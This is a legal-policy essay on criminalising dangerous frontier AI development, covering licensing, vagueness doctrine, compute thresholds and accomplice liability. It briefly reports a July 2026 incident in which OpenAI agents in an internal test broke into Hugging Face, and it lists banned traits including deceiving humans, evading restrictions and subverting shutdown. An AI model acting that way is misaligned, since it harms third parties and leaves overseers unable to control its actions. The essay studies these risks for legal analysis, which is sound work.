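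Licensing, which would require developers to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing certain models, is a more serious alternative. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over damages for governing frontier AI if they had to pick one, because regulation can require precautions before anyone is hurt. Refusing a licence also avoids the cost of a trial and a prison sentence. But licensing may not be cheaper overall, since the state has to pay inspectors and safe projects may wait months for approval.

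Weil doubts that regulators could write the right rules, because they understand frontier models less well than the developers do and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. In his view, no set of rules could guarantee safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. He uses this to argue for damages, though supporters of a ban could also cite it.

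Their better reply is that a licensing rule needs a serious penalty to enforce it. If an unlicensed project would earn $20 billion and the penalty is a small fine, the company may go ahead without a licence. Van der Merwe and colleagues themselves describe criminal sanctions as a possible response to egregious breaches of safety rules. A state could combine the two by licensing frontier training and imprisoning only people who deliberately evade the system, much as it might with explosives. This would be a much narrower crime than taking an unreasonable risk with AI.

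### Binding every rival at once

Supporters of a ban also point to competition. A developer that slows down to be safe may lose customers and staff to developers that don't, and damages do little to reduce that pressure. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which leads OpenAI to hurry and release something harmful. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm.

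The developers could agree to slow down together, but someone may sue them for it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four developers in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal deal that will make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

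Amodei had anticipated this in his essay, writing that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to begin its own safety work.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. This leaves a careful developer in a difficult position, because slowing down alone is clearly legal, but competitive pressure makes it the hardest way to slow down.

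A statutory ban would solve the antitrust problem for developers within the country, since obeying a law is not collusion. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But a ban enforced with large fines rather than criminal penalties would bind rivals too, and an exemption might make a ban unnecessary. Criminal penalties would help mainly if they made each company more confident that the others were complying, which would require a real chance of catching violators.

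### Postericide and ecocide

Some supporters of criminal law care less about incentives than about publicly condemning people who risk everyone's lives. Slabe thinks convicting the company is enough for that, because a conviction threatens its officers' careers and reputations. International criminal courts, by contrast, convict only individuals.

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a new international crime called postericide. A person commits it by intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". By near extinction, she means a process already under way that would wipe out the species if it continued. The criminal act is starting such a process or making one worse. The University of Exeter's *Manuscript workshop on Postericide* (2026) describes the crime in terms of extinction itself, not near extinction,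 and gives "AI gone rogue" as one way to commit it.

In one of McKinnon's examples, a fossil fuel company quietly funds research into cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, and later deploys the technology. Greenhouse gases keep building up in the meantime. Then the company collapses in a financial crash, the cooling suddenly stops, and temperatures shoot up to catastrophic levels. By then, nobody could recover damages from the company because it no longer exists.

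McKinnon draws on the philosopher Antony Duff, who sees a criminal trial as a way for a community to call its members to account for wrongs that concern everyone. For postericide, the community is all of humanity, including people not yet born. Ordinary people who drive cars and heat their homes would not be guilty, even though their emissions add to the danger. She has in mind people with far more influence, usually acting through states or large companies.

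Recklessness matters a great deal here because an AI executive could contribute to a catastrophe while hoping that everything would turn out fine. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a related crime, omnicide, which covers only the intentional destruction of humanity, so it might apply to a doomsday cult but would not apply to that executive.

A similar campaign, to make ecocide an international crime, has got further. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed a definition for the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. A person would commit ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while knowing that the act would probably cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-lasting, even if the damage never happened. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding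 the crime to the court's founding treaty.

Under the panel's definition of ecocide, an otherwise lawful act is wanton only if the expected damage is clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A similar test for AI would raise the same argument about benefits as a charge of recklessness. Ecocide also has the advantage that people have seen oil spills and destroyed forests, but not an AI catastrophe.

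Both proposals are only theoretical precedents. McKinnon says that international criminal law has no crime of endangerment and that all its current offences require intention. She also worries that the crime she proposes might weaken an already fragile system of international courts, and that powerful people who feared prosecution might hide what they were doing, which could make the danger worse.

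### Imprisoning people for harm that never happened

The strongest moral objection to this kind of criminal liability is that it would send people to prison for harm that hasn't happened, based on a risk experts disagree about. If 100 executives each approved a project with a 1% chance of catastrophe, about 99 of them would have hurt nobody.

McKinnon replies that we already punish drunk drivers who get home safely. The prosecutor only has to show that the driver had more than the legal amount of alcohol in his blood, not that this particular driver was dangerous. Far fewer than 1% of drunk-driving trips kill anyone, yet hardly anybody thinks it unfair to punish the drivers who harm no one.

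Punishing people only after harm occurs wouldn't necessarily be more lenient. Shavell explains that when punishment depends on harm that may not occur, the sentence has to be longer to deter people equally well. In a simple model, a certain one-year prison sentence for an act that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe deters people as much as a 100-year sentence imposed only if the catastrophe happens.

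But the comparison with drunk driving has a serious weakness. Legislators set the blood alcohol limit using data on how often drivers at different levels kill people, and they have no such data for AI models. McKinnon argues that we can sometimes ignore exact probabilities, and borrows three conditions for this from the philosopher Henry Shue. The possible loss must be massive, the cost of preventing it must not be excessive, and the loss must be reasonably likely. The last condition requires that we understand well how the loss would happen and that the circumstances that would produce it are building up.

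Climate change arguably passes this test, but it is much less clear that AI does. McKinnon herself puts AI among the dangers for which we have far less evidence and reliable theory. The July 2026 incident showed part of how a catastrophe might unfold, but experts dispute how agents would get from a break-in to killing most of humanity. A jury asked to settle that question might convict someone for holding a minority view about AI, or acquit someone reckless because one expert witness was reassuring.

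A licensing offence would avoid much of this problem. The legislature would decide how much risk to accept, and the court would only have to decide whether the defendant had knowingly trained a model without permission. She could think the danger was nonsense and still know that she was breaking the law. This is a good answer to the complaint that people couldn't know what was forbidden, but it is less convincing to those who think the risk isn't real, because they would see the law as imprisoning people for ignoring a pointless rule. People who believe the risk is real would still have to accept that some of those imprisoned had built models that would never have hurt anyone.

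## What exactly would the offence prohibit?

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer asks the company's lawyers whether a training run she is planning would be legal. A well-drafted offence would let them answer before the run starts. There are four main ways to draft the offence, and the lawyers would need to find out something different under each.

| The crime depends on | Sample offence | What the lawyers need to know on Monday |
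|---|---|---|
| Capability | Building a model that outperforms humans at most tasks | What the model will be able to do |
| Measurable input | Using more than a set amount of computation to train a model | How big the run is |
| Procedure | Training without a licence, or lying to get one | Whether the company has a licence and got it honestly |
| Failure to prevent harm | Letting an AI system do serious harm without reasonable precautions | Whether harm will follow, and which precautions a court will think reasonable |

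### The rule against vague crimes

In the United States, courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague, because the Constitution guarantees due process. The law has to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and it can't leave police, prosecutors and juries to decide that for themselves. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that state courts had read as requiring people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification. The law didn't make clear what met that standard, so people couldn't know whether their identification was enough until an officer decided.

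But a law isn't vague just because the facts are hard to discover. Suppose it is a crime to sell milk with more than a certain number of bacteria per millilitre. A farmer can't see bacteria, but she knows what the rule is and can send a sample to a laboratory. If the crime were selling "unpleasant" milk, no test could show whether she was breaking the law. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court said that what makes a law vague is "the indeterminacy of precisely what" the incriminating fact is.

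The engineer may be unsure both what her model will be able to do and which abilities the law forbids. The rule against vagueness helps her only if the law is unclear. If she understands the law but misjudges her model's abilities, she has to rely on the offence's mental element for protection.

### Banning a capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is the best-known attempt to ban AI systems because of what they can do. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people across most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

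The sponsors had used broader wording when they announced the bill three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches humans is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Resistbot's petition of 10 September, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, notes that OpenAI's president had just declared that "we are in the AGI era". Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence that OpenAI had already built something illegal.

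Outperforming people in most domains is still an unclear standard. The people could be average adults or the best specialists in each field. There is also no agreed list of domains, so whether a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at visual puzzles meets the standard might depend on how many domains mathematics counts as. More testing wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the tests should measure. A judge might resolve the vagueness by reading the definition narrowly, for instance as covering only systems that beat top experts in nearly every field. Congress could also specify tests and a maximum score. Engineers would then know the rule, but developers would have a reason to train models to score just below the limit.

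The other definition describes an outcome the legislature fears. That is a poor basis for a criminal ban, because an engineer can't tell from it what she must avoid doing. She can't run a conclusive test of whether her model could disempower humanity. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to do this would read the ban as covering nothing, while someone who thinks the danger is close might read it as covering the next model.

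Gun control shows how much more detail a criminal law needs than a general term like "assault weapons". The ban Congress passed in 1994 named particular guns, and also covered any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a list, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. This detail let gun owners check whether a rifle was legal, but it also let manufacturers remove some of the features and sell very similar rifles.

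Campaigners should be able to say what they want to ban by naming a threshold or a set of dangerous abilities, though they don't have to write the statute themselves. Some supporters of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, specifically want development to stop at the current level of capability.

### The precursor list

The Sanders and Casar bill does list some abilities. It bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means one that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six of these. According to Del Schlangen's November 2026 analysis in Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the ability to:

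- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

When announcing the bill, the sponsors also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of an ability they wanted to ban, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

Any one of these traits is enough to make a system illegal. Schlangen objects that this would outlaw models already in use, citing the sponsors' own statement in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating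 research, but a system that automates research is covered however much time it saves.

Schlangen seems right, and the trait of deceiving humans may be even broader, since a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But a court would apply the words of the statute, which seem to cover far more than a future superintelligence.

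If every frontier model already has a banned trait, the bill is fairly clear about the most capable models, which its sponsors want to stop anyway, so lawyers can tell an engineer not to start the training run. The bill is much less clear about the ordinary models its sponsors say they want to allow. If a small model explains chemistry slightly better than a textbook, for example, lawyers would have to decide whether that is "uplift".

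The phrase "could lead to" would cause more trouble if prosecutors tried to use it to add traits to the list. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. A jury would have even less basis for deciding whether some new ability could one day lead to superintelligence.

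### Develop, possess, fund or deploy

The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, whether the deployment is public or inside a company. Internal deployment matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. It is hard to determine which of a company's employees and investors would be guilty under this wording.

Banning possession creates a timing problem, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Suppose the engineer trains a model that she reasonably expects to be legal, and a test on Friday shows that it can help design a biological weapon. Her company now possesses a banned system. Unless the law gives the company time to report the model and either delete it or remove that ability, she would have been better off not running the test. Someone who downloaded a free model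 and later learned from the news that it had a banned trait would face the same problem.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the engineer saw a serious risk that her model would have a banned trait and went ahead anyway, not that she knew it would have one. This makes it harder to escape liability by refusing to test, but it also gives less protection to someone who tried to follow an unclear law and got it wrong.

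American drug law bans chemicals that are "substantially similar" to certain illegal drugs, and chemists can disagree about which ones qualify. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the ban was too vague, partly because prosecutors must prove that the seller knew either that the substance was controlled or what features made it similar to a controlled drug. If the AI bill also required knowledge, it would be easier to defend in court, but it would miss executives who suspected the truth and carried on.

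The maximum sentence is 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means a court dissolves it. The sponsors' original summary applied these penalties to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans, so a failed training run might be punishable.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that the developers themselves admit they are losing control. Sanders compares the danger to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and says it would be irresponsible to let such companies make their products more advanced. His office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The bill is meant to hold them to those promises. Casar adds that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

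Some current employees of the developers have endorsed the bill, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is good evidence that some insiders also fear superintelligence, but it is little help in judging whether a jury could apply the definitions.

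Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and also takes the danger seriously, did not endorse the ban. He told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for pushing Congress to act, but he wanted a "more measured approach".

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has responded to the objection that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is. According to the Resistbot petition, he argues that laws often regulate categories that need experts to interpret them, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The drug cases support the first point. The second is a strong argument for stopping development before anyone is certain, but the law could do that by setting a low limit that everyone understands, rather than by threatening prison for crossing an unclear one.

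### Narrower bans

The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and Casar has since suggested a smaller one. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republican support.

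But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Schlangen notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears there only once, without a definition. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in some training code is using AI to build better AI, and so is a company whose agents design, train and test their own successor unsupervised. A ban would need to draw a line somewhere between these two cases, and a lot of the work at frontier developers falls between them.

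Congress could require a named person to approve every change that an AI system proposes to a new model. That person would know exactly what the law required, but could comply by approving hundreds of changes a day without reviewing them. A stricter law might limit how much of the research AI could do. This would address the danger more directly, but compliance would be much harder to measure.

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, amid growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control. If the bill passed with unclear wording, British courts couldn't strike it down for vagueness. They could interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights law, but Parliament would decide whether to change it.

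### Limiting the computation

The engineer's question is much easier to answer if the crime depends on something she can count before she starts. The usual choice is training computation, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train the model. Stan reports that the temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

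For the most common kind of model, a rough formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. If the engineer's model has 100 billion parameters and she plans to train it on 10 trillion tokens, the run will take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit. Doubling the tokens would raise that to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

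A court is very unlikely to find that limit vague. The law would still need to specify what counts toward it, because a company might train a model up to the limit, stop, and start again under another name, or use a second model to produce the training data. Banking law has dealt with a similar trick. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report. An AI law could likewise forbid splitting up a training run to stay under the limit.

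The larger problem is that a fixed limit gets worse over time. Chips become cheaper, so more people can afford to reach it. Training methods also improve, so a model with the same abilities needs fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous model currently takes 10^26 operations, ten times the limit, and that 10^25 operations cost $20 million. Suppose also that the cost of an operation halves each year, and that the number of operations the dangerous model needs falls by two-thirds each year. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the limit could stop working:

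| Year | Cost of reaching the limit | Operations needed for the dangerous model | Cost of the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | 10 × 10^25 | $200 million |
| 1 | $10 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million |
| 2 | $5 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million |
| 3 | $2.5 million | 0.37 × 10^25 | $0.9 million |

By the third year, anyone with $1 million could legally train the dangerous model, while a university that spent $2.5 million on a harmless scientific model could be committing a crime.

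Congress could let a regulator change the limit, much as it already lets the executive branch add drugs to the list of controlled substances. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to add drugs temporarily at short notice. An engineer would only have to look up the current limit. But lowering it every year would make the offence cover many more people, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and the regulator would have to decide what happens to models trained legally under the old limit.

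A limit on training also doesn't cover what people do with a model afterwards. They can give it better tools, let it spend longer on each problem, or run many copies together. Such a limit wouldn't have applied to the computation that OpenAI's agents used while attacking Hugging Face.

For these reasons, a computation limit is better for deciding which companies to inspect than for defining a crime. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risks, but the company can argue that its model doesn't. California's SB 53 has reporting rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company whose harmless model exceeds limits like these has to do some paperwork, but under a criminal ban someone could go to prison for it.

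### Requiring permission

A procedural crime punishes people for avoiding oversight. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone knowingly trained a model without the required licence, hid a data centre from inspectors, or lied to the regulator.

*RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model bill from 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have created a federal office for frontier AI, required permits, monitored hardware, and imposed civil and criminal liability for breaking the rules. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is milder. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), it would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about their systems before deploying them.

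The Sanders and Casar bill would also require companies to get permission once its pause ended. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. They would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

Lying is the easiest of these acts to criminalise. Suppose the engineer's manager tells her to delete a failed safety test from a report to the regulator. She can tell that this is wrong without having a theory of superintelligence. In the United States it would probably be illegal already, because knowingly making an important false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Congress would mainly need to create a duty to report the tests.

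Licensing is harder because the law still has to define which models need a licence. If it covers "any model that might become superintelligent", it has all the problems of a capability ban. However, the engineer can now ask the regulator before she starts, and a written answer would protect her. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops selling items for use with illegal drugs, and gave some weight to the fact that businesses may be able to find out what a rule means by asking. A broad definition therefore does less damage in a licensing law, as long as the regulator replies quickly.

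The law should also avoid imprisoning people for honest mistakes. An engineer might start a training run because a colleague wrongly told her that the licence had arrived. If the offence covers only people who know they have no licence, she isn't guilty. The company could still pay a fine for its sloppy records.

Even a procedural rule can be vague in places. Stan reports that the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. But departments always have some vacancies, and companies may say that the rules are still unclear. If criminal liability depends on whether the pause has ended, an official should have to announce the date it ends. A president who opposed the department could also keep it understaffed, which might extend the pause for years or leave nobody to enforce it.

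The biggest weakness of a procedural crime is that it depends on the regulator's judgement. If the regulator approves a model that later kills thousands of people, and the company told the truth throughout, nobody has committed the crime. But someone who trains a harmless model without a licence has committed it. A judge could give a shorter sentence, but the conviction would still be for evading oversight, not for endangering anyone.

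### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe's proposed crime applies to companies. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company's AI system caused harm and that the company failed to prevent it. The company could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The prosecutor would not have to prove what a particular executive was thinking, which is useful when hundreds of people each knew a little about the danger.

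Britain already has crimes that work like this. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar crime covering fraud has applied to large organisations since September 2025.

In a case like the July 2026 incident, the prosecution could prove both elements fairly easily, so the trial would be about precautions. OpenAI could cite its supposedly isolated test environment, while the prosecution would cite the weakened safeguards and the alert of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue. A jury could decide whether those precautions were reasonable without knowing the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

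"Reasonable precautions" is not a precise phrase, but American courts have long accepted criminal laws with similarly imprecise terms. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law even though the legality of a business practice could depend on how unreasonable it was. Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases where someone's fate depends on estimating a matter of degree correctly. Published guidance would still help, as the British government provides for bribery. It could cover, for example, isolating a test environment or deciding who must stop a test when an alarm goes off.

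On Monday the lawyers could give the engineer a list of precautions, but they couldn't promise that a jury would later find the list sufficient. That is less worrying than under the other three approaches, because the company would be the defendant and she wouldn't risk prison.

Like other result offences, the crime requires actual harm, so a company that takes an enormous risk but causes no harm has done nothing illegal. Prosecutors could use it after small incidents, which might make developers more careful before a large one, but it couldn't stop a reckless training run before it caused harm. To do that, a legislature would have to add a licensing offence or a ban.

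A harsher option would be to remove the defence from Slabe's crime, so that a company was guilty whenever its AI caused serious harm. This would be strict criminal liability, which Slabe rejects because it would punish careful developers too. The rule would be simple to state, but the engineer's lawyers could no longer tell her which precautions would keep the company within the law. The company could be certain of avoiding guilt only if she did not start the run.

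## Who among thousands of contributors would be guilty?

Suppose a country makes it a crime to train an AI model above a certain size without a licence, and a regulator turns down a company's application. The chief executive orders the training run anyway. A research lead designs it, and a junior engineer replaces chips that fail during the run. A safety researcher tests the half-trained model for dangerous abilities. An investor's money pays for the electricity. The training method comes from a paper a university scientist published two years earlier. Several thousand other people also contribute, including data labellers, lawyers and the staff who keep the data centre cool.

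Hardly anyone wants to imprison every contributor. Criminal law has long had to separate guilty helpers from people doing ordinary work. The distinction depends mainly on what each person knew and wanted and, for senior managers, sometimes also on what they had the power to stop.

### Knowledge and purpose

Most of these people could be guilty only as accomplices, for helping the chief executive commit her crime. As an accomplice, the engineer could in principle face the same maximum sentence as the chief executive.

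A little help or encouragement can be enough to make someone guilty. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites an English appeal case in which the court considered a man who hears that someone is going to kill his wife. If he answers "oh goody", he has encouraged the murder. The help doesn't have to be necessary to the crime. A lookout is guilty of burglary even if nobody walks past, and an engineer can't escape liability by showing that the company would easily have found someone else.

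International courts have usually held people liable for helping with a crime only if their help had a substantial effect on it. But Coco (2026) notes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the help can come long before the crime and from far away. Someone who designs a weapon system could therefore be liable for how an army uses it years later.

Because so many people help in some way, guilt depends mostly on the mental element, meaning what each person knew and intended. Suppose a van owner rents to a customer who says he will use the van to rob a bank. The owner would rather there were no robbery, but he wants the rental fee. Some legal systems would convict him because he knowingly helped. Others require that he helped with the purpose of making the robbery succeed, and they might acquit him.

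American law mostly requires purpose, which is the main obstacle to Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI. But juries can infer purpose from other facts. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a man who ran a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California appeal court ruled that this knowledge alone didn't make him part of their crime, but said a jury could infer intent if a supplier charged criminals inflated prices, sold something with no legitimate use, or did an unusually large share of his business with them. The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for a very serious crime. A prosecutor would surely argue that endangering millions of people qualifies.

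### The list in the Rome Statute

Article 25(3) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists the ways a person can take part in a crime. The court can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it could not try the unlicensed training run. But anyone drafting an international AI crime would probably start from this list.

| Paragraph | Form of participation | Contribution required | State of mind required |
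|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Committing the crime alone, with others or through another person | If with others, an essential one, without which the plan would collapse | The mental element of the crime itself |
| (b) | Ordering, soliciting or inducing it | For inducing, real influence on the offender's decision | Awareness of that influence |
| (c) | Aiding or abetting it | Probably a substantial one | The purpose of helping the crime |
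| (d) | Contributing in another way to a group's crime | An intentional one | The aim of furthering the group's criminal purpose, or knowledge that it intends the crime |

Coco imagines an intelligence officer who oversees an AI surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows that the system is biased and that the government could misuse it, but thinks national security justifies it. The government then uses the flags to round people up. Under paragraph (c), the officer's guilt would depend on whether their purpose was to help with the persecution, which it probably wasn't. Other international tribunals have convicted people for knowingly assisting a crime, and the officer would be much more likely to be convicted under that rule.

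Paragraph (d) narrows this gap. A supplier who keeps an AI system running for a group, knowing that the group is planning atrocities, may be guilty even if the supplier only wants to get paid.

A person can be guilty of helping in any of these ways only if another human commits the crime. Coco argues that if an autonomous system kills people and no human had the required state of mind, nobody has committed a crime that others could have assisted. The Statute also generally requires intention and knowledge, so it would usually not cover a developer who was only reckless. Some scholars have proposed reviving joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that makes people who share a criminal plan responsible for further crimes that were a foreseeable result of it. Coco doubts that this helps, because someone still has to commit the further crime.

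A ban on unlicensed training avoids this problem. A person commits the offence by starting the training run, whatever the model later does, so other people can be accomplices. The ban would therefore reach many more contributors than an offence that depends on the model killing someone.

### Suppliers of poison

The best-known trials of commercial suppliers concern chemicals that also had innocent uses. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that had supplied Zyklon B to Auschwitz and other camps. Zyklon B was a cyanide pesticide that the camps used against lice, so the prosecution had to show that the men knew the SS was also using it to kill people.

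The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who ran the firm while Tesch was travelling. The British hanged both. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician. The court gave no written reasons, but its legal adviser had told the judges that if Drosihn had no power to influence or prevent the supply of gas, knowing how the gas was used could not make him guilty.

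This rule is generous to technicians. A prosecutor today could argue that a technician with no say over sales may still help a buyer in other ways, such as by teaching him how to use the product.

American judges at Nuremberg reached a similar result for people higher up. In 1947 and 1948 they tried 23 executives of IG Farben, a chemical company, and convicted 13, mostly for plundering factories in occupied countries or using slave labour. IG Farben also owned a large stake in the company that controlled the sale of Zyklon B, and three of the defendants sat on that company's supervisory board. The judges acquitted these three of taking part in the gassings because the evidence didn't show that they had known about the killings or had much influence over the company's management. The judges reasoned that large orders of Zyklon B were consistent with killing lice in crowded camps.

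The same judges acquitted all the executives of waging aggressive war. They worried that if they convicted anyone beyond the people who made and carried out the policy, they would have no principled place to stop. The guilty might then include a farmer who grew more food for the army, or a housewife who saved fat for munitions.

The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat had a much weaker claim to ignorance. In the 1980s he sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is used in the textile industry and to make mustard gas. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish citizens. Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles, but the judges didn't believe him. In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. An appeal court raised this to 17, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 16 and a half in 2009. The courts acquitted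 him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew of any intention to destroy the Kurds as a group.

A business that sells chips or rents out data centres can usually tell less about what its customers are doing than van Anraat could. Its products have thousands of legitimate uses, and an order for a banned model may look much like an order for a legal one. The supplier would have more reason to suspect a banned model if the customer asked it to hide the order from the licensing authority.

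### Helping by doing one's job

German lawyers have argued for decades about "neutral" acts, meaning everyday conduct that happens to help a criminal. The standard example is a shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver to a burglar. The burglar couldn't have forced the window without it, but requiring shopkeepers to question everyone who buys one would burden ordinary life too much.

In 2000, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied a compromise in a case about bank employees who helped customers evade tax by moving money anonymously to Luxembourg. A helper who knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime is an accomplice, because the work then loses its everyday character. A helper who merely thinks a crime is possible usually isn't guilty, unless the risk they see is so high that they have effectively made the customer's crime their own concern.

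Some scholars object that this gives professionals a privilege denied to a friend who does the same favour. Others would focus less on what the helper was thinking and more on whether the act makes sense apart from the crime. Under their approach, replacing a broken chip is normal work whatever the data centre is training, but falsifying its electricity records makes sense only if there is something to hide.

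The exemption for ordinary work has limits, even for very junior people. In 2022 a German court convicted Irmgard Furchner, who as a teenager had been a secretary to the commandant of the Stutthof concentration camp, of aiding more than 10,000 murders. She received a suspended sentence of two years, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in 2024. Typing letters is ordinary work, but the courts found that she knew what was happening in the camp and supported the people running it.

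### The responsible corporate officer

American law has a much harsher rule for some senior managers, who can be convicted without proof that they knew of a violation. The rule goes back to the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. A jury convicted Dotterweich but couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty.

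In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Justice Frankfurter upheld Dotterweich's conviction, writing that everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. He thought Congress had chosen to put the risk on people who could at least find out what they were selling, rather than on the helpless public. But he refused to say which employees this covered, calling any attempt to define them "too treacherous", and left the matter to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that "guilt is personal". There was no evidence that Dotterweich had even known about the shipments, and Murphy thought Congress should have to say clearly if it wanted to punish such a person.

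A later case set a clearer limit on the rule. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors then found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him a vice president in Baltimore was dealing with it. When the inspectors came back, conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

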